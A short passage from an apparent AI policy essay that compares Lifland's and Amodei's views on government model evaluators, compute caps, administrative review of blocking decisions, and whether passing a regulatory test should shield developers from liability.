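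Lifland supports such evaluators but prefers caps on research compute to capability thresholds as the main way to slow AI down. Lifland thinks the science of assessing risk is so immature that disputed judgment calls about which models to block are unavoidable. Lifland would still let the government make them, because companies cannot be trusted to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Amodei wants those decisions to follow a "well-defined administrative process", a notable change from the bill Anthropic was circulating in October, which would have required the government to prove its case to a court first.

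The law would also have to say how much legal protection a passing score gives. A developer whose model later caused harm could cite the score in court as proof that it had been careful. Amodei argues that complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from liability, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. If a pass did protect them, developers would have a strong reason to look for the easiest test that the law accepted.
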